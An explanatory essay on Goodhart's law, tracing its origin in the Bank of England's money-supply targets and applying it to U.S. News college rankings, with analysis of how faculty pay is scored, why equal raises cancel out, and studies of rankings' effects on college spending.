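# Goodhart's Law, Faculty Pay and College Rankings: How Measures Fail as Targets

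## What Goodhart's law says and why colleges care about their rank

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, coined the phrase half in jest for a 1975 conference, with monetary policy in mind. Writers on education, medicine, management and computing have since applied the law to almost any case in which an organisation rewards a number and gets the number without the thing it was meant to measure.

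American college rankings are an unusually well-documented case of Goodhart's law. Every year the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks colleges by a composite score. The score has long included professors' average pay, which the magazine treats as a sign of quality, so a college that raises pay gains points whether or not teaching improves. Goodhart's own case concerned the quantity of money in Britain, and it is less clear-cut than the law's reputation suggests.

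### The British money supply

Around 1970 the Bank of England wanted to know whether it could predict the demand for money, that is, how much money people and firms choose to hold at given incomes and interest rates. If this relation was stable, the Bank could treat money growth as a sign of where incomes and prices were heading. It could also slow that growth by raising interest rates, without telling banks how much they could lend. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett did the statistical work, published in 1970 in the Bank's *The importance of money*, and found a fairly stable relation for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which also includes deposits that pay interest. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge.

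The Bank then used the finding as one argument for abolishing direct controls on bank credit, which had been in force almost continuously since 1939. Under the new regime, which began in 1971, banks were free to compete and offered much better interest rates on large deposits. For a time, competition was so fierce that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. Such loans increased £M3 without financing any spending. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his equation failed within a couple of years of his estimating it. M1, which the Bank had not chosen, continued to behave as before.

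Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad. Statistical relationships involving money broke down in most developed countries in those years, but the one that failed worst nearly always used the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. *Problems of Monetary Management*, the paper he took to Sydney in 1975, describes Britain's experience of the new regime as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In it he stated the pattern as a law, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control.

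The evidence behind the sentence was thin. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account, Goodhart calls it a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The early 1970s also brought an oil shock, a property boom and a bust, and his critics blamed the surge in £M3 on lax policy. Those disturbances explain why money relations failed in general, but not why the chosen ones failed worst. Selection might explain that, because central banks chose the definition that had fitted past data best, and a relation picked for its unusually good fit will probably fit later data less well even if nobody uses it to set policy. £M3 was also not a formal target when it first became unreliable, since Britain published monetary targets only from 1976.

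A better test of the law came after it had been named. The Conservative government elected in 1979 made a published target for £M3 central to its economic strategy, despite the Bank's warnings that the relation was too unreliable for this. At the time, a scheme known as the corset limited the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and banks had learned to route business around it. When the scheme ended in the summer of 1980, £M3 rose by nearly 5 per cent in one month, more than double what Goodhart and his colleagues had forecast. Incomes did not surge in the same way. The government missed its target, but inflation, which the target was meant to reduce, still fell at about the pace it had wanted. Goodhart attributes this to high interest rates, a strong pound and a harder line with the unions.

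### The slogan, and two related laws

Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated the law as the rule "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities, cited Hoskin and gave the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example in *'Improving ratings'* was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

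Goodhart's sentence concerns a relation between two quantities, and what happens to it when someone pushes on one of them in the hope of moving the other. It is also hedged. The regularity only tends to collapse, and it does so under pressure, which leaves open how much pressure it can stand. Strathern's version has one quantity, no pressure and no hedge. Read literally, it condemns every target anyone has ever set. (Goodhart has not always been careful on this point either, and the wording he gives in his memoir has regularities collapsing without any "tend to".)

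Two other ideas from the same years overlap with the law. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, police departments under pressure to solve more crimes gave burglars lighter punishment for confessing to other burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, gives a mechanism for the law. People adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so an equation fitted to their behaviour under one policy will give misleading predictions about the effects of another. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was low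 when inflation was high. Governments thought they could create jobs by accepting more inflation, but the pattern broke down once workers and firms came to expect the inflation. Goodhart accepts that the Lucas critique is at the core of his law but thinks the law is somewhat wider, because the authorities also change their behaviour. Once they have announced a target, they have a motive to overlook manipulation and declare success.

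There is some dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) puts Campbell first and Goodhart second, each working independently. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) says only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. A much-cited statement of Campbell's law dates from 1979, four years after the Sydney conference, but Jeff Rodamar has traced earlier versions to 1969.

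### What "collapse" can mean

Some fixed terms help in comparing a central bank with a college. The goal is what people want, such as good teaching, which they usually cannot measure directly. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use instead because it has been correlated with the goal in the past. A proxy becomes a target when someone attaches rewards or penalties to it. The stakes are how much those being measured gain or lose when the target's value changes. Optimisation pressure is how hard people or algorithms search for ways to raise the proxy. High stakes usually bring strong pressure, but not always, because an organisation may have much to gain from a better number without knowing how to get one.

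The word "collapse" is imprecise, because people use it for different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant complain that the law has been interpreted in so many ways that its meaning may now be ambiguous. Their own description, that further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful", covers two distinct outcomes.

Suppose a ministry judges schools by the share of pupils who pass a reading test, and some schools respond by drilling pupils on old papers. A high pass rate may now reflect either good teaching or mere drill, so parents can no longer use it as a proxy for how good a school is.

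Now suppose that every school drills equally and every pass rate rises by five points. The schools stay in the same order, so the parent can choose between them as well as before. But the ministry would be wrong to conclude that children read better than they did, because the proxy has risen without any change in the goal.

Drill also takes time. If it replaces the hours pupils used to spend reading books, their reading, which is the actual goal, may end the year worse than that of earlier pupils. This can happen even while pass rates climb and still rank the schools in roughly the right order.

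Each kind of failure requires different evidence. Researchers can show that a proxy no longer separates good from bad by comparing how closely it followed the goal before and after it became a target. To show that the proxy rose without the goal improving, they need an independent measure of the goal over the same period. To show harm, they must find that this measure fell. Britain's £M3 plainly failed as a signal, since its growth stopped predicting incomes, yet inflation fell. Strathern's degree classes also became less useful for telling students apart, but this does not show whether students were learning more or less.

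### What a place in the ranking is worth

U.S. News published its first college ranking in 1983, based on a survey of college presidents. Later in the decade it combined the survey with other measures. In the fall of 1987 it began listing at least the top 25 national universities and the top 25 liberal arts colleges, up from about ten of each.

A government sets a monetary target to steer the economy, but the magazine's ranking became a target because readers act on it. The magazine itself doesn't pay colleges for a high rank or fine them for a low one. In the 1990s, a market research firm found that two-thirds of the parents of high-achieving students about to enter college thought the rankings "very helpful" for judging a college's quality.

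In *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, the economists James Monks and Ronald Ehrenberg (1999) estimated how a college's rank affects its admissions. They studied the classes that entered 30 highly selective private institutions, including Amherst and Yale, from 1988 to 1998. They compared each year's admissions results with the rank published the previous fall, controlling for lasting differences between institutions, yearly changes that affected all of them, and endowment per student. When a college fell one place, its acceptance rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points and its yield, the share of accepted students who enrol, fell by about 0.2 points. With fewer applicants and more accepted students going elsewhere, the college had to accept applicants it would otherwise have rejected, and its average score on the SAT, the main admissions test, fell too. The drop in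 scores was about 2.8 points per place at the very top of the ranking and shrank further down, reaching zero at around 16th on the fitted curve.

Falling in rank also cost the colleges money. They left their published tuition alone, perhaps because cutting it would look like a sign of decline, and gave larger grants. When a college fell ten places, students on financial aid paid about 4 per cent less.

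Rank often moved for reasons that had little to do with the college, so declining quality is unlikely to be the whole reason that colleges lost applicants when their rank fell. U.S. News kept revising its method, and Bryn Mawr fell from 5th to 23rd in a single year, more than a change in its teaching could plausibly explain. Circularity is harder to rule out, because U.S. News used acceptance rates, yield and test scores to calculate rank, so good admissions results could be a cause of a high rank as well as an effect. Monks and Ehrenberg used the previous year's rank to limit this problem, but say they could not formally test whether they had removed it. They were able to check one prediction after Cornell, where Ehrenberg taught, rose from 14th to 6th in 1998, a year their data didn't cover. Their estimates implied that Cornell's acceptance rate would be about 3 points lower, its yield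 about 1 point higher and its SAT scores about 8 points higher. A senior administrator told them that the actual changes were at least that large, which supports their estimates, though only with one college and one administrator's word.

Colleges have another reason to worry about a single bad year, because one low ranking can lead to another. The weaker admissions results that follow count toward the next ranking, and the administrators who answer the survey may rate the college lower because they read the rankings too.

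Their sample contains only famous institutions, and some observers have argued that nobody looks at the rankings further down. In *Reaching for the Brass Ring*, Ehrenberg (2001) responds with the case of Hobart and William Smith Colleges, which had long been in the second quartile of the national liberal arts colleges. In 2000 a senior administrator there failed to send U.S. News the current year's data. The magazine used the old figures, which understated the college's performance on several measures, and the college dropped into the third quartile even though the education it offered had not changed. The college fired the administrator. Its new president obtained a letter from U.S. News saying that with the correct data the college would probably have stayed where it was, and the college passed this explanation on to guidance counsellors at the high schools that regularly sent it students.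 The president spent much of his first months in office repairing the damage because he was worried about applications and the morale of students, faculty and alumni.

College presidents regularly say in public that no single number can capture the quality of their institutions and that they ignore the rankings. Ehrenberg does not believe that they ignore them, and governing boards have sometimes given presidents a reason to care. In 2007, Arizona State University's governing board agreed to a contract that promised the university's president, Michael Crow, a bonus if its U.S. News rank improved.

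## How faculty pay becomes ranking points, and why a race for them cancels out

A college president who wants a better rank needs a part of the score that money can change quickly. Graduation rates depend on students who enrolled up to six years earlier, and other presidents' opinions of the college change slowly. Faculty pay is easier to change because a governing board can raise it in a single budget. But U.S. News scores each college's pay relative to pay at other colleges, so if all colleges raise pay together, they spend more without improving their scores.

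### Why pay was a plausible proxy

Professors can change jobs, so a college that pays more than its rivals has more candidates to choose from and loses fewer of its best people to other colleges or to industry. If colleges ignored rankings when setting pay, better-paid faculties would probably be somewhat better on average. Pay is also easy to measure, while outsiders can hardly observe the quality of teaching, let alone compare a physics department in Texas with an English department in Maine.

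Better-paid professors are not necessarily better teachers. Research universities decide how much to offer a professor based largely on that person's research. Average pay also depends on how rich a college is and on what it teaches, since professors of business or engineering usually earn more than historians. Pay was therefore a rough proxy from the start, and the magazine gave it only a modest share of the score.

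### From pay to rank

The 2012 edition, which came out in 2011, combined sixteen components. Gnolek, Falciano and Kuncl (2014), in *Modeling Change and Variation in U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, describe the calculation. For pay, U.S. News took a college's average faculty compensation over two years and adjusted it for local living costs, so that a college in an expensive city would not look generous merely for paying enough to cover the rent. It then turned the result into a z-score:

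z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the college's adjusted pay, m is the average for all the colleges in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely colleges are spread around that average. A college that pays exactly the average gets a z-score of 0, and one that pays a standard deviation more gets 1. The magazine multiplied the z-score by pay's weight, which was 7 per cent, did the same for the other fifteen components, and added the results. It then rescaled the totals so that the top university had 100, rounded them to whole numbers and ranked the universities. Universities with the same rounded score tied.

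Suppose, with invented figures, that average adjusted pay is $120,000 and the standard deviation is $20,000. A college that pays $130,000 has a z-score of 0.5, and pay adds 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035 to its total. If it raises pay to $140,000 and no other college changes its pay, pay adds about 0.07.

How many places a college gains from the extra 0.035 depends on how close the next colleges' scores are. In the 2027 edition, according to CBS News' *Here's how Michigan schools rank in the 2027 Best National Universities*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came first with 100 points, the University of Michigan 25th with 84 and Michigan State 69th with 69. One point moved a college about a place and a half between 1st and 25th, and about three places between 25th and 69th.

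Pay's weight has fallen slightly since 2012. University of South Florida's *U.S. News & World Report 2024 Best Colleges Metrics* (2023) lists it as 6 per cent in the 2024 edition, with another 3 per cent for the student-faculty ratio and 2 per cent for the share of faculty who work full-time. It is probably still 6 per cent in the 2027 edition, because the reported weights leave little room for a change. That edition added a measure of graduates' earnings, worth 5 per cent, but the weights in *Pepperdine Improves Four Spots in 2027 College Rankings*, from the student newspaper Pepperdine Graphic, suggest that it replaced a measure of graduates' debt worth the same. Student outcome measures total 52 per cent in both editions. The newspaper gives faculty resources as "11% to 15%", which fits the old 11 per cent with or without the 4 per cent for faculty research.

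A raise can lift a college's score by more than the official weight on faculty pay suggests. U.S. News also gives points for spending per student (10 per cent of the score in 2012 and 8 per cent in 2024), and that spending includes the cost of instruction, much of which is professors' pay, so a raise counts twice. The components also tend to rise and fall together, because rich and famous universities do well on most of them. Gnolek and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, because of this, each component's actual contribution differed substantially from its official weight.

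After a scandal over data from Columbia University, U.S. News took many of its numbers from sources other than the colleges. For faculty salaries, however, it still relied primarily on what colleges reported and used federal data for those that sent nothing, Kelchen (2023) notes in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*.

### What one place costs

Gnolek and colleagues rebuilt the U.S. News formula to find out what a university would have to do to climb. Their model covers the 268 national universities in the 2012 edition. U.S. News did not publish the figures for pay, test scores or spending per student, so the researchers estimated these from other sources, mostly federal data. The model put every university within four places of its published rank and matched the exact rank for about a fifth of them. The researchers achieved this good fit partly by adjusting the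 living-cost figures until the model's ranks lined up better with the published ones, so the fit is weaker evidence for the pay component than for the rest.

Their example is the University of Rochester, Falciano's employer, which then ranked in the mid-30s. Its average adjusted compensation was $140,793. To rise one place through pay alone, with no change at other universities, Rochester would have had to raise that average by $6,500, or 4.6 per cent, to $147,293. Raising the graduation rate from 84 to 86 per cent would have had the same effect. Improving the student-faculty ratio alone could not have moved Rochester up a place, because that component counted for so little. The raise is also a yearly cost, since a university that let its pay fall back would lose the points.

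One place is less than the normal variation in the rankings. Gnolek and colleagues studied ten years of ranks for 130 universities and concluded that, for most of the top 40, differences of up to about two places from a university's own average rank are noise. For universities further down, the range was four places or more. They then ran 2,000 simulations in which no university got better or worse and each one's figures varied only at random around their usual level. The simulated ranks moved about as much as the real ones, or slightly more.

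Even a change of two places may be too small to interpret from one year to the next. Grewal, Dearden and Lilien (2008), in *The University Rankings Game*, modelled the yearly moves of 47 leading universities from 1999 to 2006. By their estimates, a university ranked 15th had a 90 per cent chance of being within four places of 15th a year later, but only about a 64 per cent chance of being within two. Some of those moves will have reflected real changes at the universities, so the estimates don't measure noise alone. Still, a college could give the $6,500 raise and fall the next year through bad luck, or rise three places through good luck and credit the raise.

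People who know that rankings are noisy still welcome a rise. Lee Kats, a dean at Pepperdine University, said in September 2025 that a move of two or three places is insignificant. A year later, Pepperdine rose from 84th to 80th, which is still inside the band for universities at that level. Kats called the rise exciting because some of the indicators behind the rank had improved.

A large rise in the rankings costs far more. Gnolek and colleagues ran another 2,000 simulations to see what would have taken Rochester into the top 20. In the combination that worked, the university paid each professor $10,000 more and spent $12,000 more per student, which together would have cost over $112 million a year. Faculty pay is a small part of that. Rochester reported ten students per professor, so the raise comes to only about $1,000 per student. The university would also have had to raise its graduation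 rate from 84 to 90 per cent, cut its acceptance rate from 38 to 25 per cent and increase the share of alumni who donate from 17 to 27 per cent.

Even all those changes were not enough unless Rochester's reputation also improved. The package included a rise in its rating by other universities' leaders from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and in its rating by high school counsellors from 3.9 to 4.5. Rochester usually landed at or near 20th with those ratings, but without them it typically finished between 25th and 30th and never reached the top 20. Such ratings hardly move, and Rochester's rating by its peers had not changed in the eight years before U.S. News revised the survey in 2011. Gnolek and colleagues put the chance of the necessary rise at less than 0.01 per cent, but they base this on ordinary yearly variation, which may be a poor guide to a university that spends a decade remaking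 itself.

The estimated price of rising one place is $6,500 per professor. Some press accounts give it as $10,000, but that figure is part of the package for reaching the top 20. Both figures are likely to be too low if rivals respond. The $6,500 estimate assumes that rivals do nothing, and the top-20 simulations vary rivals' figures at random, with none of them trying to climb.

### Why equal raises change nothing

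Suppose that every college adds the same sum, c, to its adjusted pay. Each college's pay becomes x + c and the average becomes m + c. The spread doesn't change, because every college is as far from the average as before. So the new z-score is

((x + c) − (m + c)) / s = (x − m) / s,

which is the old one. Now suppose instead that every college raises pay by the same percentage, so that all pay is multiplied by some factor k (1.05 for a raise of 5 per cent). The average and the standard deviation are multiplied by k too, and it cancels:

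(kx − km) / (ks) = (x − m) / s.

Z-scores for pay also don't change if every college gives the same percentage raise plus the same flat sum, so no college gains or loses points. An example with three invented colleges shows this and what happens when only one of them raises pay. The z-scores are in brackets.

| | College A | College B | College C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 (−1.22) | $120,000 (0) | $140,000 (1.22) |
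| All add $10,000 | $110,000 (−1.22) | $130,000 (0) | $150,000 (1.22) |
| All add 10 per cent | $110,000 (−1.22) | $132,000 (0) | $154,000 (1.22) |
| Only B adds $10,000 | $100,000 (−1.37) | $130,000 (0.39) | $140,000 (0.98) |

In the last row, A and C lose points even though they pay the same as before. Z-scores across a group always add up to zero, so one college can gain only what the others together lose. The loss is easy to see with three colleges, but with 268, a $6,500 raise at one of them lifts the average by about $24, which no rival would notice. The college that gives the raise sees the points as the result of its own effort.

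A flat raise does not cancel exactly, because the rankings adjust pay for living costs. A raise of $5,000 counts as $4,000 where living costs are 25 per cent above average, and as $6,250 where they are 20 per cent below. If every college gave its professors the same dollar raise, colleges in cheap towns would gain a little on those in expensive cities. Equal percentage raises have no such effect. Equal percentage increases in spending per student also cancel under the method U.S. News used in 2012, which took the logarithm of spending. Every college's logarithm rises by the same amount, so the z-scores do not change.

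Because the scale is relative, a university can improve and still fall in the rankings. When the University of California, Los Angeles slipped from 15th to 17th, UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's No. 2 Public School Ranking* explained to graduates that U.S. News converts its raw data to a standardised scale. Even if higher pay improved teaching at every college, the rankings would not show it.

### A game between two colleges

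Colleges may keep giving raises for the sake of rank even if equal raises achieve nothing. A simple game with invented figures shows why. Two colleges of similar quality are next to each other in the ranking, and each has 1,000 professors, so a raise of $6,500 per professor costs a college $6.5 million. If only one college gives the raise, it takes a place from the other, which is worth $10 million to the winner and costs the loser the same amount. If both give it, or neither does, the order stays the same. The table shows one college's result in millions of dollars.

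| | Rival holds pay | Rival raises pay |
|---|---|---|
| College holds pay | 0 | −10 |
| College raises pay | +3.5 | −6.5 |

If the rival holds pay steady, the college does better by raising it, since it gains $3.5 million instead of nothing. If the rival raises pay, raising is still better, since the college loses $6.5 million instead of $10 million. The rival faces the same choice, so both raise pay, neither moves in the rankings, and each is $6.5 million worse off than if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither college can do better by holding alone, because it would lose $10 million while the other raised pay.

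In this game, a raise is a college's best move whenever a place is worth more than the raise costs. When both colleges give the raise, neither gains a place, so each loses the cost of the raise, however much a place is worth. A small cut in the weight given to pay might therefore make the race more expensive. With a weight of 6 per cent instead of 7, a college needs a raise about a sixth larger to earn the same points, or roughly $7.6 million in the example. This is still less than the $10 million a place is worth, so both colleges would pay it.

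The $10 million raise probably costs far more than one place in the rankings brings in through tuition. If Monks and Ehrenberg's estimate for a ten-place fall can be divided evenly among the ten places, each is worth about 0.4 per cent of what students on financial aid pay. A college that collected $100 million a year from those students would gain $400,000 by rising one place. That is a small fraction of the cost of the raise, so a college that cared only about tuition revenue would not enter this race.

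However, colleges want more than a financial return. Pavlov and Katsamakas (2024), in *Tuition too high?*, summarise a theory by Bowen (1980) in which colleges seek reputation and prestige above all, will spend without limit to get them, and spend everything they take in. A board with these aims does not ask whether a place in the rankings pays for itself. The raise also brings benefits besides rank. If it keeps a good chemist from leaving, part of the $6.5 million was worth spending anyway, so the true price of the place is lower.

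The game also leaves out the benefit to professors. For society as a whole, much of the cost of the raise is a transfer to them from students, donors and taxpayers. Whether the raise has other effects depends on the supply of good professors. In the short run that supply is nearly fixed, and colleges bid against each other for the same people. Over decades, higher pay everywhere might draw more able people into academic careers, which might improve teaching.

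Two colleges that competed this way every year might learn to hold back, since each would know that the other would respond to a raise with its own. Such restraint is much harder among hundreds of colleges, because a college cannot tell whether a rival raised pay to improve its rank or to keep its economists, and it cannot punish one rival without hurting the others. An open agreement to hold pay down would probably break antitrust law.

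### Even and uneven races

When colleges all raise faculty pay equally to climb the rankings, they waste money and their order stays the same, just as schools keep their order when they all drill students equally for tests. Pay is then no better or worse a guide for applicants than it was before.

Pay becomes a worse guide to teaching quality only when colleges respond unequally. Suppose a college with excellent teachers pays them $125,000 and one with mediocre teachers pays $120,000. The second raises pay by $10,000 to improve its rank, while the first spends its money on tutors. The second college now scores higher on pay, so a parent who relies on that score will choose the college with worse teachers.

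Statistically, raises that have nothing to do with teaching act like added noise. Suppose that the correlation between pay and good teaching was 0.5 before anyone chased rank. If colleges then give raises that vary as widely as pay itself did, and without any relation to teaching, the correlation falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. If every college gives the same raise, however large, it stays at 0.5. The size of the average raise determines how much money the race wastes, and the differences between raises determine how much information the measure loses. (If the best teaching colleges happened to give the largest raises, pay would even become a better guide.)

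### Winston's arms race

The idea that colleges spend heavily just to keep their places is older than most of the research on the U.S. News formula. In *The Positional Arms Race in Higher Education* (2000), the Williams College economist Gordon Winston compared the market for undergraduate education to an arms race. He argued that a college's position depends mainly on its student subsidy, the difference between what it spends on educating a student and what the student pays after aid.

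A college that spends $50,000 per student and charges $20,000 gives each student a $30,000 subsidy, so each dollar of tuition buys $2.50 worth of education. At a college that spends $25,000 and charges the same $20,000, a dollar buys only $1.25 worth. The first college is the better bargain, so more students want to go there and it can pick the strongest. To improve its position, a college must find the money to spend more or charge less.

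Higher faculty pay increases the subsidy as long as tuition stays the same, so colleges would have a reason to compete on pay even if no magazine ranked them. This makes it harder to tell how much of any rise in pay is due to the ranking. But the formula also favours raising spending over cutting tuition. In 2012 it gave points for higher pay and higher spending per student but had no component for price, so a college that cut its tuition gained no points directly. Winston saw the same preference in the market as a whole, where colleges typically let costs rise to improve their position but do not let prices fall.

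Winston also argues that a college responds more to a challenge from below than to one from above. The two-college game may explain this if losing a place hurts more than gaining one helps. Suppose a gain is worth $5 million and a loss still costs $10 million. A raise costs $6.5 million, so neither college will start the race. But if a lower-ranked rival raises pay anyway, the college above it loses $10 million unless it spends $6.5 million to match the raise.

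A college can match a rival's raise only if it has the money. Any subsidy beyond tuition usually comes from gifts, endowment income or state funds. If a college spends 5 per cent of its endowment each year, a $5 billion endowment provides $250 million, and a raise that costs $6.5 million takes less than 3 per cent of that. A $200 million endowment provides only $10 million, and the same raise takes nearly two-thirds of it. The rich college can therefore match almost any raise by the poor one, while the poor one must drop out of the race, cut something else or charge its students more. Races are likely to be fairly even between neighbours of similar wealth, while pay gaps between rich and poor colleges are likely to grow.

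Pavlov and Katsamakas study the case in which students pay for the race. They built a computer model of two colleges that live on tuition and compete for applicants, who look at rank and financial aid. Each year, reputation brings in applicants and revenue, and the colleges spend the revenue on more reputation. Tuition, debt and spending per student all rose in four of the five scenarios, in which the colleges pursued a better ranking, ran a fund-raising campaign, improved their facilities or pursued excellence in general. All three fell in the fifth, in which the colleges ignored the rankings. The model shows that competition can push prices up, contrary to the usual expectation, but it cannot show how much of the actual rise in tuition came from this, because the result depends on rules that Pavlov and Katsamakas chose.

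Students from poor families may lose the most. *Are Arms Races in Higher Education a Problem?* argues that such races, driven by the growing rewards of an elite degree, have raised costs sharply and threatened need-based financial aid. A college that wants to rise in the rankings has a reason to shift its aid to applicants with high test scores, whether or not they need it.

The order at the top barely changes. Of the 50 leading national universities, 47 were on the list in every edition that Grewal and colleagues studied, and they moved about one and a half places a year on average. Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale were always in the top five. A university's rank the year before helped predict its current rank even after Grewal and colleagues controlled for its standing on the main components. We would expect this stability if universities were spending heavily to cancel out each other's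 moves, but also if they were ignoring the ranking altogether, because wealth and reputation change slowly. Ranks alone can't show which is happening, but pay and spending should, since they would rise faster in a race.

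## The evidence that rankings changed pay and spending

At least one college planned to raise average faculty salaries purely to improve its rank. Ehrenberg, who saw an early draft of its strategic plan, does not name the college but describes it as a small liberal arts college in a Middle Atlantic state, in the bottom quarter of its national list. The draft's writers did not discuss whether higher pay would attract better professors, keep current ones or improve their work, or whether students would gain more if the college spent the money on something else. Ehrenberg told a member of the governing board how strange he found this, and the final plan contained nothing about spending more to improve the ranking.

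The incentive to raise pay had evidently reached a college far from the top of the rankings. The case is weaker evidence of a race, because the college dropped the idea easily and Ehrenberg does not report what it later paid its professors.

Rankings can also give a college a reason not to save money. Members of the finance committee of Cornell's board once berated the administration for not holding costs down as a business would. Ehrenberg explained that if Cornell alone cut its spending, its rank would fall and it would find strong students harder to attract. The two-college game has the same logic. It is less clear whether Cornell would have made the cuts otherwise, because this argument is useful to any administrator who doesn't want to cut a budget.

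### Baylor's ten-year plan

Baylor University, a Baptist university in Texas, had a ten-year plan, Baylor 2012, that called for a rise from 81st among national universities to at least 50th, according to Times Higher Education's *US rankings opponents struggling to turn tables*. Until the plan began in 2002, Baylor had mainly been an inexpensive teaching university for the children of Texas Baptists. According to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Baylor balances religion and academics*, the university planned for professors to teach less and publish more, and their tenure would depend on it.

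Baylor increased its scholarship offers from $38 million in 2001 to $86 million in 2005 to improve its admissions figures, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. It also spent more than $400 million on facilities over the decade, as the Waco Tribune-Herald's *Baylor 2012 still a work in progress 10 years later* reported. Its rank changed much less than its spending. Halfway through the plan, Baylor University's *Highest-Achieving Freshman Class Arrives As Baylor Attains Its Highest-Ever Ranking* (2007) announced a rise to 75th. Baylor was 71st in 2014, two years after the plan ended, but *Baylor again among Big 12's top 2, Texas' top 5* (2019) reported that it had fallen to 79th.

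These sums do not show how much Baylor spent to raise its rank. The $400 million paid for athletic facilities, parking garages and residence halls as well as a science building, and U.S. News does not count spending on recreation or housing. Baylor also had religious aims. *Transformation takes time*, published by In Trust, describes the plan's main purpose as finding and rewarding professors who shared the university's Christian vision. Baylor might have spent much of the money even without the rankings.

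### What a number does to spending

U.S. News has treated colleges differently depending on their position, which helps separate the effect of the ranking from a college's other reasons to spend. In 1990 it gave individual ranks only to the top 25 in each national list and put the rest into broad tiers, in alphabetical order. It extended individual ranks to the top 50 in 1995 and to about the top 120 in 2003. If an individual rank puts pressure on a college, spending should rise more at colleges that have one than at those that don't.

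Such comparisons usually use difference in differences, which subtracts the change in spending per student at the unnumbered colleges from the change at the numbered ones over the same years. This removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a general rise in salaries.

For the years up to 2010, this comparison gives a rise in total spending of about $4,291 per student at national universities and $3,314 at national liberal arts colleges. Estimates in percentages imply smaller sums, perhaps because large dollar changes at the richest colleges pull up the dollar average. The main change in how colleges divided their money was in instruction. They also spent more on student services, academic support and activities outside education, and the pattern differed between universities and liberal arts colleges. The results stayed much the same after allowing for each college's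 revenue and endowment, so the numbered colleges were probably not spending more merely because they were richer.

The comparison has three weaknesses as evidence for a pay race:

- U.S. News gave numbers to the colleges with the highest scores, and spending is part of the score. A college already on its way up, with a growing budget, was therefore more likely to get a number. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, which is doubtful over two decades.
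- Instruction budgets consist largely of salaries, but a college can spend more on instruction by hiring more teachers at the same pay.
- The subtraction hides any race that both groups joined. If unnumbered colleges also raised spending to keep up, the estimate is too low.

Public colleges offer a second test, with a clearer before and after. In 1990 U.S. News added 115 public colleges that had never appeared in its rankings. The magazine did this for its own reasons, not because of anything the colleges had done that year. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Alex Whalley compared them with about 320 other public colleges from 1987 to 1995. Before 1990, spending per student had grown at about the same rate in both groups.

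Inside Higher Ed reports that state funding per student rose by 58 per cent over the whole period at the newly covered colleges and by 48 or 49 per cent at the others. *The Power of Attention*, a later version of the study, estimates that the ranking raised spending per student by 3.2 per cent and state funding by 3.4 to 6.8 per cent. The ranking did not affect tuition. The colleges put more money into scholarships and instruction and less into research.

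Some details suggest that the ranking itself caused the increase in state funding. The increase was larger in states where more people bought U.S. News at newsstands. It was also absent at colleges that the magazine placed clearly lower than an older guidebook had, which would be odd if these colleges had been growing for some other reason.

The effect was small in dollars. The newly covered colleges spent about $7,300 per student in 1989, so 3.2 per cent is roughly $230, far less than the thousands of dollars in the other comparison. The two comparisons cover different years, colleges and categories of spending, which explains part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to treat the larger figures with caution. According to NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges*, Jin and Whalley think the colleges received real resources but do not know whether the money was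 worth spending. A legislature might increase spending per student because the magazine counts it, and neglect things that get less attention.

Robert Morse, who was in charge of the magazine's method, has denied that the ranking rewards colleges for raising costs, pointing out that it counts only educational spending. Kelchen, in *Burning Money on the Quad?*, replies that this category includes research, which does little for first-year students, and that the formula doesn't require colleges to spend the money well.

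### Whether rank brings in money

A college can compete for rank longer if a better rank helps pay for the effort. In *College Rankings as an Interorganizational Dependency*, Bastedo and Bowman (2010) studied the 225 national universities in the 1998 ranking and tested whether a university's tier that year predicted its income from various sources in 2000, 2002 and 2006. They controlled for its 1998 income from the same source, its reputation among other universities' leaders, whether it was public or private, and later changes in its graduation rate, retention and admissions.

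Universities in the bottom tier fell behind those in the top 50. By 2006 the gap attributable to tier was about 0.3 standard deviations for federal research money and for out-of-state tuition, and 0.45 for research money from industry. The second tier differed little from the first. Tier had no clear effect on in-state tuition, foundation grants or total alumni giving, but it affected the share of alumni who gave anything by about half a standard deviation. U.S. News counts that share and ignores the amount, so this result may partly reflect colleges asking more graduates for small gifts.

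Bastedo and Bowman also ran the analysis in reverse and found little sign that income predicted a university's later tier, which makes it less likely that they reversed cause and effect. But their model's only measure of quality in 1998 is a reputation score, and universities in the top and bottom tiers differed in many other ways. Research grants are also a poor source of raises for the whole faculty because most of the money is tied to particular projects, while out-of-state tuition is more flexible.

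### The missing study of faculty pay

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the ranking on professors' pay. The closest study, *The Impact of U.S. News College Rankings on the Compensation* (2018), relates college presidents' salaries to their colleges' ranks, using a fixed-effects model that follows the same colleges over time. The same design would suit a study of professors' pay.

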